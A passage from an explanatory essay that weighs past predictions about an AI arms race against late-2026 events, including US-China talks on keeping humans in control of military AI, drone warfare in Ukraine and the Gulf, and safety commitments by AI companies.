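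Progress since September has been slow. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent then said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

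This agreement goes further than the pledge of November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, a system like the one *+972* described in Gaza would easily comply. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

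Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI after the summit, though he had previously opposed such rules and gave no details. At the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", a shorter version of Putin's 2017 remark. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In the race model, too, the danger is greatest when the gap between rivals is small.

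Britain wants a wider agreement, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* notes that he will need both American and Chinese consent.

### The verdicts

The prediction of rivalry has come true. In September 2017, Musk expected China, Russia and soon every country with strong computer science to compete for superiority in AI. The United States and China now compete openly, and many smaller countries have their own programmes, though Russia has fallen far behind. The prediction was fairly safe, because China had already published its AI plan.

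Roff and Scharre were describing the present rather than forecasting, and by the usual definition of an arms race they were right at the time. That definition now leaves out most of what is happening, because companies pay for the systems that armies later use. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could create one. The talk continued and the rivalry grew, but other factors contributed, including China's own ambitions and the success of chatbots after 2022. The claim about the effect of the talk can't be tested, because nobody can rerun those years without it.

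*Racing to the Precipice* makes a conditional forecast that cannot be tested yet, because nobody has built the decisive AI it describes. Its most useful prediction in the meantime is that companies with close rivals will take fewer precautions. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence against a strict version of this prediction, while Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier pledge supports it.

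Armies now use AI in war. Putin's forecast that drones would fight future wars has been partly fulfilled, and much of the evidence comes from his own army's war in Ukraine. That war also counts against his prediction that a side would surrender once its drones were destroyed, because soldiers on both sides have kept fighting after losing enormous numbers of them. Allen and Chan's suggestion that AI might let weak states and armed groups strike precisely at long range has also been partly fulfilled. Iran and the Houthis in Yemen can hit distant buildings with cheap drones, but most of these fly to coordinates entered beforehand and need little AI.

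No war over AI is known to have happened by December 2026. Governments may have secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but no such operation has become public, and sabotage of that kind would not be a war. Musk's claim about the cause of a third world war cannot be tested because he gave neither a date nor a probability. If such a war began over something else, he could still say that AI rivalry had been the more likely cause beforehand.

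Whether Putin was right that the leader in AI will rule the world depends on what counts as leading. American officials say the United States is ahead, but it does not rule the world, and it could not protect Amazon's buildings in the Gulf from Iranian drones. The claim has therefore failed if any lead is enough. A more reasonable reading is that Putin meant a lead so large that nobody could challenge it. No country has such a lead, so the claim cannot yet be tested.
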